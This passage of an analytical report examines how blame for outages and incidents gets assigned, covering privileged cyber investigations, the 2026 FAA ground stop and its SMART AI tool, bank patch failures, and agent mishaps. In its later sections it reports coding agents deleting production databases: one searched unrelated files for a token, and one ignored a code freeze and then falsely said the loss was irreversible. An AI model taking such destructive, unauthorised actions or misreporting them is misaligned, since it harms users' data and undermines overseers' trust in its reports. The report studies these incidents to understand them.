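The dispute may also end without anyone establishing a cause. If both sides think there is a 40% chance that a court would apply the exclusion, the claim is worth about $18 million to them, ignoring legal costs and the vendor's share. They could settle for roughly that amount without agreeing on why the power failed. If the settlement is confidential, the utility's original explanation will probably remain the only public one.

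### Findings that nobody writes down

Investigations of cyberattacks offer evidence of what happens when findings can be used in court. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A report explaining how a company could have prevented an attack would be very useful to the people suing it. Companies therefore try to bring investigations under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their experts prepare for expected litigation.

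Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, interviewed 69 people about how insurance and lawyers affect investigations. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people who worked in insurance and 5 others, including regulators. The researchers drew 12 general statements from 29 interviews about the role of insurance, and rejected one after inviting practitioners to challenge the statements in an online workshop. The other 40 interviews examined the lawyers' advice. The lawyers would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them written summaries for comment.

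Lawyers become involved early, according to the interviews. A company with cyber insurance calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. That firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list, and a lawyer often hires them on the company's behalf. Almost all the lawyers interviewed then stayed in control by meeting regularly with the investigators.

Most participants said they discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommended repairs in writing. "If I know there's likely to be litigation, we don't produce a report," one lawyer said. Another used to have a report written in about 75% of cases. After a court ruled that Capital One's report on a data breach was open to discovery, that lawyer went without one in at least 75% of cases. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested formal reports in fewer than 5% of cases.

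When investigators did write reports, some lawyers suggested changes to make the company look less culpable, including some that obscured the root cause. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable".

The figures for individual lawyers and investigators are their own estimates, not independent counts of reports. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, and did not track how many people declined. They also avoided firm conclusions about whether legal control had made security worse, because participants had an interest in defending their professions. But they interviewed employees of 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that had partnerships with more than two cyber insurers. The study is therefore good evidence that the practice was common in the United States, but weaker evidence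 of how much damage it does.

A comparison with Britain supports the idea that fear of lawsuits drives the practice. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme approach was much less common there, where litigation over data breaches matters less.

The study did not cover AI failures, but American companies that expect to be sued over one would face the same discovery rules. Leaving findings unwritten could be even more harmful in those cases, because investigators may have to run the same version of a model many times and compare the results to show that it contributed to an incident. A lawyer can explain a weak password over the telephone, but other engineers can't check hundreds of test results from an oral summary.

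A cyber insurer may have to pay the damages if its customer loses a lawsuit, so both benefit when little about an incident is written down. Woods and colleagues found that insurers mostly accepted this, and that one of the largest in the United States saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. AI exclusions could also end this arrangement, because the insurer would want written proof of the cause and the customer's lawyer would have another reason to avoid creating it.

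### Protecting candour without hiding the facts

The main argument for privilege is that people investigate more honestly when their words cannot be used against them. One lawyer told Woods and colleagues that a company needs candour to improve its security, but that a frank assessment can become a "roadmap for plaintiffs". Without privilege, some companies might not investigate at all. Privilege also covers communications but not the underlying facts, so a company generally cannot withhold existing logs by sending them to a lawyer.

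Lawyers also had practical objections to written reports. Some reports used loaded phrases such as "a flagrant culture of non-compliance", and recommendations could be obvious or promote the investigators' own products. Most of the lawyers did not think companies were less likely to follow oral advice, but a sizeable minority did. Several investigators said written findings helped security staff get funding for repairs.

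Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, attribute lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep findings confidential. But a client can give up that confidentiality, as Cruise did when it published its law firm's review of the robotaxi crash, including embarrassing internal messages. By then regulators already had the video, so Cruise had less to protect than a company whose failure is still unexplained.

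Woods and colleagues discuss a proposal to create a legal protection specifically for cyber investigations, which would let companies record what went wrong and share it without giving plaintiffs the report. But consumers and shareholders would then find it harder to win compensation from a careless company. To balance this, lawmakers could also require companies to collect, document and share specified evidence. For an AI-involved incident, this could include the model's version, logs and permissions.

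Woods and colleagues also suggest publicly funded investigations like those of the NTSB. Courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions about cause in damages suits, but injured people can still use its factual evidence. The same rule could work for AI if companies had to preserve the evidence.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, set up a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. Engineers could learn from the reports without knowing which company was to blame. Because a voluntary system would still miss many incidents, the paper also recommends mandatory disclosure of severe ones.

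The same blueprint urges insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would counter the advice to write nothing down, and insurers could enforce it because they control the payment. But if the policy excludes AI, the utility in the example would have to produce a report that could cost it $28 million. Keeping the report out of injured customers' lawsuits would not help if the insurer could still use it to refuse the claim. The requirement would work better in a policy that explicitly covers AI, because the utility could report the AI's role and still be paid.

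## The American outages of November 2026

Courts and forensic engineers can take years to settle a cause, but the public has to judge the first explanations within days. Several large American systems failed in quick succession in November 2026. Microsoft's email and messaging services went down on Thursday the 12th, the FAA stopped departures nationwide on Friday the 13th, and JPMorgan Chase's banking systems failed on Monday the 16th. An internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed the same week as Chase's. Microsoft, the FAA and Chase all gave conventional causes, and each had an interest in what the public believed about its outage.

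The ground stop is the most useful of these cases for judging such explanations, because the FAA had just expanded an AI system and several organisations with opposing interests have since publicly explained the failure.

### The launch of SMART

On 10 November the FAA extended an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) puts its cost at $875 million. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including flight paths, weather and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest other routes. The FAA says the system helped reroute 180 flights in a trial around Washington that autumn, saving an average of 10 minutes on each.

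Three days after the expansion, radar feeds and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the "technical problem" at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. In its first statement, the FAA mentioned only "communication issues" and said technicians were investigating. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA later counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

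A reporter noticed the timing and asked Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, about SMART on live television. He replied, "We're looking at that" (Tangermann, 2026, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*). The same day, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), the startup that designed SMART, denied that the tool or its "integration with FAA and ATC" (air traffic control) had caused the ground stop, and Mullin said there was no indication of a link. Leaders of the Transportation Department and the FAA repeated this on Saturday.

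Those early denials were weak evidence. ASI could check whether its own software was running normally, but it issued its statement while technicians were still looking for the fault. The FAA regulates aviation safety, but it had also bought SMART and was operating it, so it was judging its own purchase. It had also been slow to question its approval of the 737 MAX. In October, House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. They complained that front-line safety staff had little say in its development and had received limited training. A finding that AI was involved, in SMART's first week of national service, would have greatly strengthened their case.

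Old equipment was a convenient explanation for the administration. On the day of the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said modernising the system would cost $50 billion. MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) reports that the administration asked Congress for $50.1 billion four days later, and that President Trump blamed old technology and Democrats. In the decision rule A > C + pF, C is the cost of a conventional finding. C can be negative if the finding helps win funding, and a party may then prefer that finding even when an AI finding would cost nothing.

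The suspicion of SMART also had a weakness, since it rested entirely on timing. The FAA changes its systems often, and after a failure people naturally look for whatever changed last. Suppose the FAA makes 12 well-spaced changes a year that a reporter would find suspicious (the figure is invented). A ground stop on a random date would then have about a 13% chance of falling on the day of one of these changes or in the three days after it. Such a coincidence justifies an inquiry, but it does not reveal much about what the inquiry will find.

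### Evidence for a network fault

Another change took place much closer to the failure. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing copper lines with fibre and old Cisco routers with newer ones from Juniper. On the afternoon of 13 November, it was installing a Juniper router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas.

According to the FAA, the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This overwhelmed the older routers, some 25 years old, so even centres far from Arkansas intermittently lost radar and radio signals. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the FAA's early findings pointed to two sources, the radio facility in El Dorado and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both.

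That recovery is the best public evidence for a network fault. The flood could have been a symptom of another problem, but if blocking its sources ended the disruption at the centres, the flood very probably caused it. But L3Harris blocked both sites, so the recovery does not show how much each contributed, and Amarillo's part remains the least explained. Engineers may also have made other changes in the same hours.

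SMART also seems to have had no way to cause the flood. A team near Washington uses it to prepare recommendations, which go to the FAA's command centre and then to controllers for consideration. Bad recommendations could send aircraft along a poor route, but they could not make a router in Arkansas attempt hundreds of connections a second.

SMART could more plausibly have contributed through the data it collects, because a new system drawing on 200 streams might add traffic to a fragile network. The FAA traced the flood to a radio site and a radar site, which gives this idea little support. But the agency does not appear to have said whether SMART's data travel over the L3Harris network, or whether SMART kept running while the network recovered. If it did, its data feeds would be a very unlikely cause. Comparing network traffic before and after 10 November would also help test this idea.

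SMART's advisory role could make a future mistake harder to recognise. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, has said that the AI "does the math" but the human operator decides whether to take its recommendation. If a traffic manager accepts a bad recommendation, investigators could easily name the manager's decision as the official cause, much as driver error can be cited in almost every Autopilot crash. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a comparable AI tool in service, so there is no foreign record to consult.

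A router fault is more believable because one has caused an FAA outage before. A 2009 outage delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) adds that officials saw no sign that the 2026 ground stop involved a cyberattack or was connected with Microsoft's outage that week.

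None of this explains why the router flooded the network. Democratic senators made this point in a letter to Duffy on 17 November: "Identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed." They wanted the FAA to stop installing the new routers until it had found the root cause. By their estimate, L3Harris had installed only 400 of more than 3,600.

### What each party blamed

The organisations involved agree that the trouble concerned routers, but each has described it in a way that favours itself.

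| Party | Explanation | Who would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent move from copper to fibre made the problem worse | Nobody in particular, though the lasting repair is new software from the router's maker |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper | The device worked as the installer had configured it | L3Harris |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network poorly, and the FAA supervised it too little | Mainly L3Harris, partly the FAA |

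L3Harris (2026) published its explanation on 30 November, the day before the first of two congressional hearings. The statement mentions years of "exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification" and admits no mistake in the installation. It also promises investment in monitoring, which suggests that the company saw room for improvement. The next day, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford blamed "a bad installation".

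These accounts may well describe the same fault. *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that a broadcasting feature on the Juniper device should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old Cisco routers. If that is right, "incompatibility" and "wrong configuration" describe the same mismatch. The choice of term still matters because it can affect who is blamed. The installer is to blame if it should have known to turn the feature off, but the maker shares the blame if it had promised that the device would work safely with the old routers. The FAA might have avoided the problem by replacing the old routers sooner.

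Burke and Narcisi (2026), in *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers*, report that more than 60 similar devices had been running without incident. This makes a defect in every unit less likely than a problem specific to El Dorado, such as its settings or its new fibre circuit. The FAA still turned off the same function on the other devices as a precaution. Burke and Narcisi also quote a source close to the incident, who said nobody had yet determined that the device malfunctioned, or even that the flood was the root cause.

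Duffy's account changed as the inquiry went on. The day after the ground stop, he blamed "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". Two days later he told CNBC that the new routers "didn't go down" and pointed to the old Cisco equipment, an explanation that suited his request for money. On 2 December he told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the El Dorado router and that the FAA should have provided "far better oversight". ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) also reports that he described the fault as a loop that kept sending out data packets.

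The December version deserves more weight than the earlier ones because Duffy presumably knew more by then and because it was less convenient for him. If a contractor set up a new router badly and the government failed to supervise the work, spending more on new routers would not by itself prevent a repeat. Duffy still put most of the blame on L3Harris. Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that contractors need supervision "every step of the way".

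### Why it matters that nobody blamed SMART

L3Harris and HPE had a strong reason to name SMART if they had evidence against it. Each was under suspicion for the most disruptive air traffic failure in 25 years, and a fault in another company's AI system would have drawn attention away from them. L3Harris also ran the network, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice unusual traffic from a new system. Three weeks later, neither had publicly suggested that SMART was involved.

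How much this silence shows depends on how likely the companies would have been to speak up. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that SMART contributed, and thinks that there is a 30% chance that both companies would have stayed silent if it had. If SMART played no part, they would certainly have stayed silent. The suspicion then falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1)

or about 3%. But L3Harris depends on the FAA for its contract, and HPE sells equipment for the FAA's network, so both might hesitate to attack the agency's most prominent new project. If the chance of silence was 80%, the suspicion falls only to about 8%. These figures are invented, but the lower chance of silence seems more realistic for L3Harris, which was already disputing the Transportation Secretary's statements in public.

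This and the recovery after L3Harris blocked the two sites make a conventional cause much more likely than an AI one. The FAA was probably right that SMART was not involved, although it benefited from saying so.

### The dispute over logs

Outsiders have not seen the evidence behind the explanation of who was at fault. Duffy told the Senate subcommittee that he could not get the logs from L3Harris "because they own it". The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports his accusation. L3Harris told ABC News that it disputed the claim that it had not provided network test logs. The two sides may be referring to different records, because logs from tests after the ground stop would not necessarily show what the network did during it. A dated list of the records L3Harris handed over would settle most of the dispute.

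If Duffy is right about ownership, the FAA relied on a network to keep the national airspace safe without having a contractual right to its records. A clause giving the agency automatic copies would have prevented the dispute. The same arrangement would matter for SMART, but neither the FAA nor ASI appears to have published who holds that system's logs.

The FAA had also been unable, by early December, to interview a key witness, the L3Harris technician who worked on the router. According to Bedford, the technician tried and failed to install it in October, then returned on 13 November and had considerable difficulty. Investigators were testing the equipment in L3Harris's laboratory in Florida, with FAA staff present, and Duffy asked the FBI to send agents to rule out a cyberattack. After a plane crash, the NTSB would supervise such tests, and unlike the FAA, it had no contract or purchase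 to defend.

Shortly after the hearing, the Transportation Department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Duffy's memo mentions "potential misrepresentations" about pre-deployment testing, installation quality, and monitoring and response. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and promised to cooperate. It has a lot at stake given the scale of the disruption, which The Straits Times puts at more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and over 1.5 million passengers, a higher count than the FAA's.

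The inspector general can examine records that the FAA says it could not obtain. But the request, as reported, concerns the contractor's performance, not SMART or the FAA's supervision. An investigator who stayed within those limits could confirm a bad installation without checking the AI system. The audit that House Democrats requested in October would fill that gap if the Government Accountability Office included SMART's connections to the network.

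Nobody had published a final finding by 2 December. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who told the Washington Post that investigators had not reached a final determination.

### Microsoft and Chase blame software bugs

Microsoft and Chase also gave conventional causes, but with much less public evidence. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises both explanations. Microsoft attributed its nearly 24-hour disruption to a previously undetected bug introduced in July, together with heavier network traffic and reduced server capacity. It said the outage had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI agents. Chase blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems and found no evidence of a cyberattack. An FBI official traced the failure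 to a software release Chase had rolled out earlier that day.

The ground stop suggests several tests for conventional explanations. A credible one describes a mechanism in enough detail for others to check, and the failure should end when engineers remove the supposed cause. The explanation is more convincing if rivals with access to the evidence accept it, or if it embarrasses the party that gives it. Independent investigators should be able to see the records. If an AI component was present, someone should also have examined its role, because leaving the AI out of an explanation does not rule it out as a cause.

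| Test | Ground stop | Microsoft | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed mechanism | Yes, with sites and message rates | Some detail | Very little |
| Failure ended when engineers removed the cause | Yes, after they blocked two sites | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agreement from others | Rivals agree about the routers but not about fault | None reported | An FBI official blamed a software release |
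| Embarrassing to the party | Partly, since Duffy admitted weak oversight | Yes, the bug was its own | Yes, the bug was in its own systems |
| Records open to independent investigators | In dispute | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI's part examined | Denied, with few details | Denied for AI agents only | Not mentioned in the reported explanation |

An explanation with a poor result may still be true. Software bugs often cause outages, and companies rarely publish their full internal records. Microsoft's explanation, that an old bug combined with unusual load, is quite believable because many bugs do no harm until a system is under strain.

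However, Microsoft denied only that an agent played a part in running the service. That could be true even if an AI tool had written or reviewed the faulty code in July, so the denial doesn't settle whether AI contributed at all. No published evidence suggests that an AI tool did either. Amazon's denial about its store outages in March was broader on this point because it covered AI-written code.

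### Patches for flaws that AI had found

Chase's explanation did not mention AI, but it could be true even if AI played a role, as reports soon suggested. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked both the NSA failure and "banking outages" to badly implemented security patches. It explains that advanced AI models find software flaws much faster than people can, so companies hurry to fix them before attackers with similar tools exploit them. It also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches were behind the disruptions.

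The congressional account is consistent with those of Chase and the FBI, since a patch is a software release and a faulty patch contains a bug. But it is the only one of the three that includes the reason for the release.

The evidence is still indirect. Neither Warner's office nor the reported testimony identified a particular patch, the flaw it was meant to repair or the model that found the flaw. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had problems that week, but Lichtenberg reports that their customers were seeing delays on transactions involving Chase. The phrase "banking outages" could therefore describe the effects of several bad patches or of one failure at Chase that affected the other banks.

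The scale of the patching makes the explanation plausible. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the recent outages to "a deluge of patches". His company sells products that businesses buy when they worry about attacks, but Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance similarly told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully.

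Suppose that a bank applies 100 patches a month and that one in 1,000 causes an outage. It can expect 0.1 outages a month, or roughly one every ten months. If AI tools raise the number of patches to 1,000, and hurried testing doubles the failure rate to two in 1,000, the bank can expect two outages a month. That is 20 times as many, although no AI system need be running in anything that fails. Engineers who review each outage separately will find an ordinary bug in an ordinary patch every time, and they may never notice that the number of patches is the larger problem. (These figures are invented as well.)

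Leaving the flaws unpatched might be worse than the outages. Steinhauer compares the work to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to fall once companies fix the underlying problems. A fair assessment of the AI's effect would compare the outages with the break-ins that the patches prevented. Nobody can count those break-ins directly, so the outages are easier to see.

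Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, blames the way organisations are using these tools. An AI system can find a weakness in seconds without identifying what else a repair will break, and the person who approves the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If the tool also exaggerated the danger or recommended many changes at once, it would have contributed more directly than by just finding a flaw. The patch records at Chase and the NSA could show whether that happened, but neither has published them.

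### How far back the chain goes

Whether the Chase outage counts as AI-involved depends on where an investigator starts the chain of events, because the definition requires an AI component somewhere in the chain but does not specify how long the chain can be.

| Failure | AI running in the system that failed | AI wrote or recommended the change | AI created the need for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
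| Ground stop | FAA and ASI deny that SMART played a part | No specific evidence | No specific evidence |
| Microsoft | Microsoft denies a role for AI agents | Not disclosed | No specific evidence |
| Chase | Not reported | Not disclosed | Congressional sources point to AI-driven patches |
| NSA | Not reported | Not disclosed | Congressional sources point to AI-driven patches |

An investigator who counts only AI running in the failed system would exclude all four on the present evidence. One who also counts AI that creates the need for a change would probably include Chase and the NSA. Both would include Amazon's Cost Explorer outage of December 2025 if the employees are right that the agent itself deleted the environment.

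To decide whether AI contributed to the outage at Chase, an investigator would ask whether the bank would have released the same software on the same day, after the same amount of testing, if no AI had found the flaw. If a routine update would have contained the same bug, AI did not contribute. If the bank skipped a week of tests because it feared an AI-assisted attack, AI did contribute, even though a person wrote the patch and another approved it.

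This test can reach back too far. The outage also would not have happened if a programmer had not written the original flaw, perhaps decades ago, or if the bank had never moved its accounts onto computers. A label that covers every distant influence is not useful, so an analyst has to decide how far back to trace the causes based on the purpose of the analysis. Chase's engineers can prevent a repeat by testing patches properly, however the flaw was found. A government trying to measure how powerful models affect banks and power grids needs to look further back, or it will miss the increase in patches. Insurance disputes could depend on the same choice, since an AI exclusion with the phrase "arising out of" might or might not apply to a patch that AI only prompted.

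Recording direct and indirect AI involvement separately would avoid most of this argument. A report could state that no AI system was running in the failed service, that staff wrote the patch without AI help, and that an AI tool had reported the flaw 48 hours earlier. Readers could then apply their own definition of an AI-involved incident, which they can't do when a report says only "software bug".

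### The Homeland Security Secretary's theory

Mullin, the most senior official to blame AI, offered the least evidence. On 16 November he told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", which Lichtenberg describes as the administration's preferred term for AI in general, so Mullin may not have meant that a machine more capable than any human had attacked the country. His source was a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact theorised that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up.

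Mullin weakened the theory in the same interview. He called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. Unrelated failures can have a common background cause, such as pressure to patch quickly, but he gave no example of a self-repairing program at the FAA, Microsoft or Chase. Three days earlier he had said there was no indication that SMART was linked to the ground stop.

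Like the congressional account of the bank outages, this theory describes AI forcing changes faster than older systems can absorb them. The theory fits the ground stop poorly, because the FAA had planned the router replacement as routine work and a technician had first attempted the installation in October.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longstanding critic of AI companies, wrote the next day that AI appeared to be partly responsible for the outages. He told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact" and doubted that the public was getting "full candor" or that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. He also had a personal grievance, having been stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because of the ground stop.

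Marcus was right that the investigations were incomplete, as the FAA still said the root cause was under investigation. The following day, Warner's office connected the bank failures with patches, which gave some support to his doubts about candour. But an incomplete investigation leaves every cause open, including the conventional ones, and he offered no specific evidence that AI had contributed to the FAA's or Microsoft's failure. He suggested that outside researchers might investigate from public logs, as some had done with incidents at OpenAI. But the most useful logs for the ground stop and the bank failures are private, and even the Transportation Secretary said he could not get the FAA's.

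## Operators who blamed the AI

Markwayne Mullin, who blamed "super intelligence" for the November outages, had no AI product to protect. A business that rents a coding agent from another firm doesn't have one to protect either. If the agent destroys the business's data, blaming the agent draws attention to the vendor. Amazon built Kiro, so blaming Kiro would have drawn attention to Amazon itself.

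On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in an X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found mismatched login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

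To do so, it searched for an access token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let the holder delete production data. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Crane believed the backups had been deleted too and restored a three-month-old copy. He spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

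Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the recovery took only 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought somebody was already handling the request. If so, the agent caused the deletion, but an ordinary human mistake made the disruption last most of a weekend. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Crane's post quotes Cooper replying to an early alert that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

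### Three companies, often confused

Some reporters misidentified the company behind Cursor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", and Leib calls it Railway's code editor. The startup Anysphere made Cursor, and WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) lists Anthropic among the rivals SpaceX hopes to beat. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the purchase, so SpaceX did not yet own Cursor in April.

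These distinctions matter for deciding what to repair. Anthropic trained the model that deleted the volume, Anysphere, which makes Cursor, decided which commands needed a person's approval, and Railway decided what a token could do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic together as developers, and its automated classification gives the main cause as "AI".

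Reporters found no public explanation from Cursor or Anthropic in the week after the deletion. Cursor's documentation page *Agent Security*, as of May 2026, suggests how the company might have defended itself. By default, an agent needs the user's approval to run terminal commands, but users can turn on automatic approval if they "accept the risk". They can also list commands that may run without approval, though Cursor warns that this feature is "not a security guarantee".

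Crane reproduces a command that an agent would normally run in a terminal, so somebody at PocketOS may have approved it or allowed such commands in advance, or Cursor's approval check may have failed. Crane doesn't say which. A failed check is possible, since he cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what agents do. But if PocketOS had turned approval off, his post leaves out a choice his own company made.

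Crane instead emphasised the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle I was given". This is weak evidence of the cause. A language model can reread the commands in its transcript, but it composes its explanation for choosing them only when asked, and it tends to go along with an accusing question. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reasonably doubts that a chatbot which has just made a major mistake can apportion blame for it. The agent also quoted a safety rule about destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. It had sent the deletion directly to Railway without using git, so it broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording.

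### The token, the missing check and the backups

Railway also blamed the AI. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had called an old part of Railway's interface. Describing it as a customer's AI assigned responsibility for the agent to PocketOS. But in a longer reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also described weaknesses in the company's own service. His account differs from Crane's on several points.

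| Weakness | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful token | Every token had full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| No confirmation | One command could destroy production data | Commands sent by programs took effect at once, while deletions on the website could be undone for 48 hours |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with the data | Off-site copies survived, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |

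Crane seems to have been wrong that tokens could not be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab describes a type of token that can be, and a token limited to staging should have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. Crane had a stronger case about the missing confirmation, and Railway effectively conceded the point when it extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. Railway's off-site backups were of little use to a customer who did not know about them.

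The agent still contributed to the incident. An engineer fixing a login problem on a test system would probably not have searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete storage. But a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the agent, and a delay before deletion would have let PocketOS undo the damage in minutes.

Crane blames the agent in his post's title, but he spends more of the post criticising Railway. He calls the event a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, and mentions that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do, which blames Railway even for that decision. When critics objected that he was blaming everyone else, he replied that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*. He also compared the vendors'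 safeguards to airbags that a car buyer had paid for but that didn't exist. The comparison is fair if Cursor's approval check failed, but much less so if PocketOS had switched it off.

Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent had erased his course platform a few weeks earlier, described a similar loss very differently, titling his account *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He added backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion, but Chandler notes that none of his preventive measures changed the agent. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev called the episode "a bit embarrassing" because he teaches Terraform, the tool that carried out the deletion.

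The two men's interests may explain part of the difference. Crane had to answer to paying customers for a lost weekend and was considering legal action, so accepting fault could have been expensive. Grigorev writes for people who want to learn from technical mistakes, and a frank account suits that audience. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the facts differed. Grigorev had let his agent run the deployment commands, while Crane maintains that nobody asked his agent to delete anything.

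### Why Replit accepted fault

A vendor may also admit that its AI failed. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders and was trying the product in public. He had ordered a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the agent had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

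Replit had few other parties to blame. It supplied the agent and hosted the database, so it could not blame a separate hosting firm, as Cursor's maker could have. It could have blamed Lemkin for trusting the agent with live data, but it sells to people who want to build software without managing such details. Telling them they needed an engineer's caution would have undermined the product. Lemkin had also posted the agent's replies as he went, so Replit had little chance of hiding the agent's role.

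Replit also had little to lose by the admission, since it had a backup and the refund was presumably small. Masad could announce a repair almost at once. Development and production databases would be separated automatically, which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him as saying would prevent a repeat "categorically". Replit thus acknowledged both the agent's action and an ordinary engineering weakness, the lack of that separation. Masad may simply have believed that his company was at fault, but the experiments on how readers judge companies' excuses suggest that admitting a controllable fault was also good for business.

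The agent had told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but Nolan (2025) reports that it could. This is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own failure. The Stack criticised Lemkin for accepting the claim and called the affair a "social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" ("vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI). That is too dismissive, since a working backup limits the harm of a deletion but doesn't excuse an agent that ignores an order to change nothing.

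### A chatbot's promise and a "mutant algorithm"

An operator that blames an AI system may still have to pay for what the system did. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned advice from the airline's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

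Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it a remarkable submission. Air Canada may not have meant to go that far, but it did not explain its reasoning. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

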